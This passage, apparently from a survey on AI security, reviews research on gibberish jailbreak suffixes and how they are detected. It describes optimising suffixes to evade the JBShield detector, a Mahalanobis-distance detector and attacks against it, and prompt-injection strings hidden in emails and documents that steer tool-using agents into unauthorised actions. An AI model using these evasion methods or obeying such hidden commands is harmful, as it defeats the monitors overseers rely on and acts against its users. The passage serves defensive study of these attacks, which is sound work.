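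Derya and Sunar then optimised suffixes against JBShield as well as the model. JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both the harmful and jailbreak directions, so an attack can evade it by suppressing either one. The new suffixes always activated the jailbreak direction but almost never the harmful one, and JBShield missed nearly all of them. In the most successful setting, 53.4% made the model comply without being flagged.

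Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts each had a fairly consistent relation to the refusal direction from layer to layer. Activations for prompts with the new suffixes lay between the two groups at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. A suffix can therefore make a harmful request look less harmful at one layer without making it look harmless throughout the model.

Derya and Sunar built a new detector around this inconsistency. It measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $f$. They collected these lists for 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and computed each group's average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a prompt to a group is

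$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt is from the group's average, relative to the group's normal variation. Suppose each prompt is described by two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt for which both are 0.1 above average has a distance of about 1.0. If one is 0.1 above average and the other 0.1 below, the distance is about 4.5, because that combination is unusual even though neither number is unusual by itself.

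The detector computes the distance to both groups and uses the smaller one. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the suffixes optimised against JBShield. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the new detector caught all 164 of those suffixes. With 1% false alarms, it caught 81%.

The new detector caught 88% of ordinary GCG suffixes, which the 7.1 figure doesn't describe, while JBShield caught 98%. JBShield may have done better partly because its calibration includes examples of the attack it has to detect, while the new detector's doesn't. The new detector did even worse on readable attacks, catching 58% of those made with PAIR, whose activations are close to those of harmless prompts.

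The detector also caught every harmful request written in Zulu or encoded in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. That is good for security, but the detector could be flagging anything unlike its English examples. If so, it would also flag harmless requests in Zulu, a weakness similar to that of perplexity filters. The 5% false-alarm rate can't rule this out because it comes from ordinary English prompts.

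*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a different detector, which follows signs of harm from layer to layer. The paper reports no false alarms in four open models on standard sets of code and school maths problems, two kinds of text that trouble perplexity filters. On a set of general instructions, the false-alarm rate was between 3% and 6%. These figures are for harmless prompts, so they don't show how well the detector would catch a gibberish suffix.

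An attacker who knows about any of these detectors can try to evade it and fool the model at the same time. Derya and Sunar's best attempt against their own detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps. The two aims conflict because lowering the refusal signal tends to make the activations unusual. This evidence comes from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a better search might find a way around the conflict. Some defences act on the mechanism instead of flagging the prompt, for example by reducing the attention that a suffix receives.

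### How recent models respond

Most experiments in the earlier sections used small open models, many from 2023 and 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports some of the few results on newer closed models. The researchers studied *agents*, models that use tools such as email, and hid commands in the messages and documents the agents read. Each command was in plain English, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the command, for example by sending an unauthorised email.

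Researchers optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, selected cases that worked there, and tried the same text on other models. Some searches produced a separate string for each task, and others produced one string for many tasks.

| Model | Separate string for each task | One string for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
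| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The strings kept some of their effect on much larger models from the same family but had little effect on most other models. Suffixes transferred far better to GPT-3.5 in 2023, but the results aren't directly comparable because following a hidden command is a different task from answering a harmful request. The readable command may also account for some of the successes.

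The low rates also don't show that GPT-5 or Claude would resist strings optimised on them directly. GCG needs a model's weights, so outsiders can test closed models only with strings optimised on other models. The search may also have been weak. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradients with random suggestions, the search did about as well on Qwen3-4B. Readable attacks refined through repeated attempts on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, and the best method worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations.

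Few published tests cover the newest leading models. Hofer and colleagues tested closed models from 2025, and *SALSA*, a November 2026 paper on suffixes, tests its method on two older closed models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. We can't tell from either paper how often an optimised string would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

Outside testers also can't easily tell whether the model itself resisted a string, because a company's service may check the prompt before the model reads it or the reply before the user sees it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that in tests on 13 models, filtering replies with the classifier Llama Guard 3 cut the success of GCG-based suffixes from 64.7% to 8.5%. The filter blocked 52% to 56% of replies for all three kinds of suffix tested, because it classified replies by their harmfulness and not by the style of the prompt. It did not change how the models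 themselves responded to the suffixes.

A model's own resistance is easier to see when people run the model on their own computers, because no company filter stands between them and the model. Four of the six such models in Pratap and colleagues' study, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, refused all 100 readable jailbreaks with no added defence, so that resistance must come from the models themselves. However, it applied only to single messages, and all six models gave harmful replies to some attacks spread over several turns. The study did not test optimised suffixes, so its result can't be extended to gibberish. Running GCG directly on such models would measure their own resistance to it.
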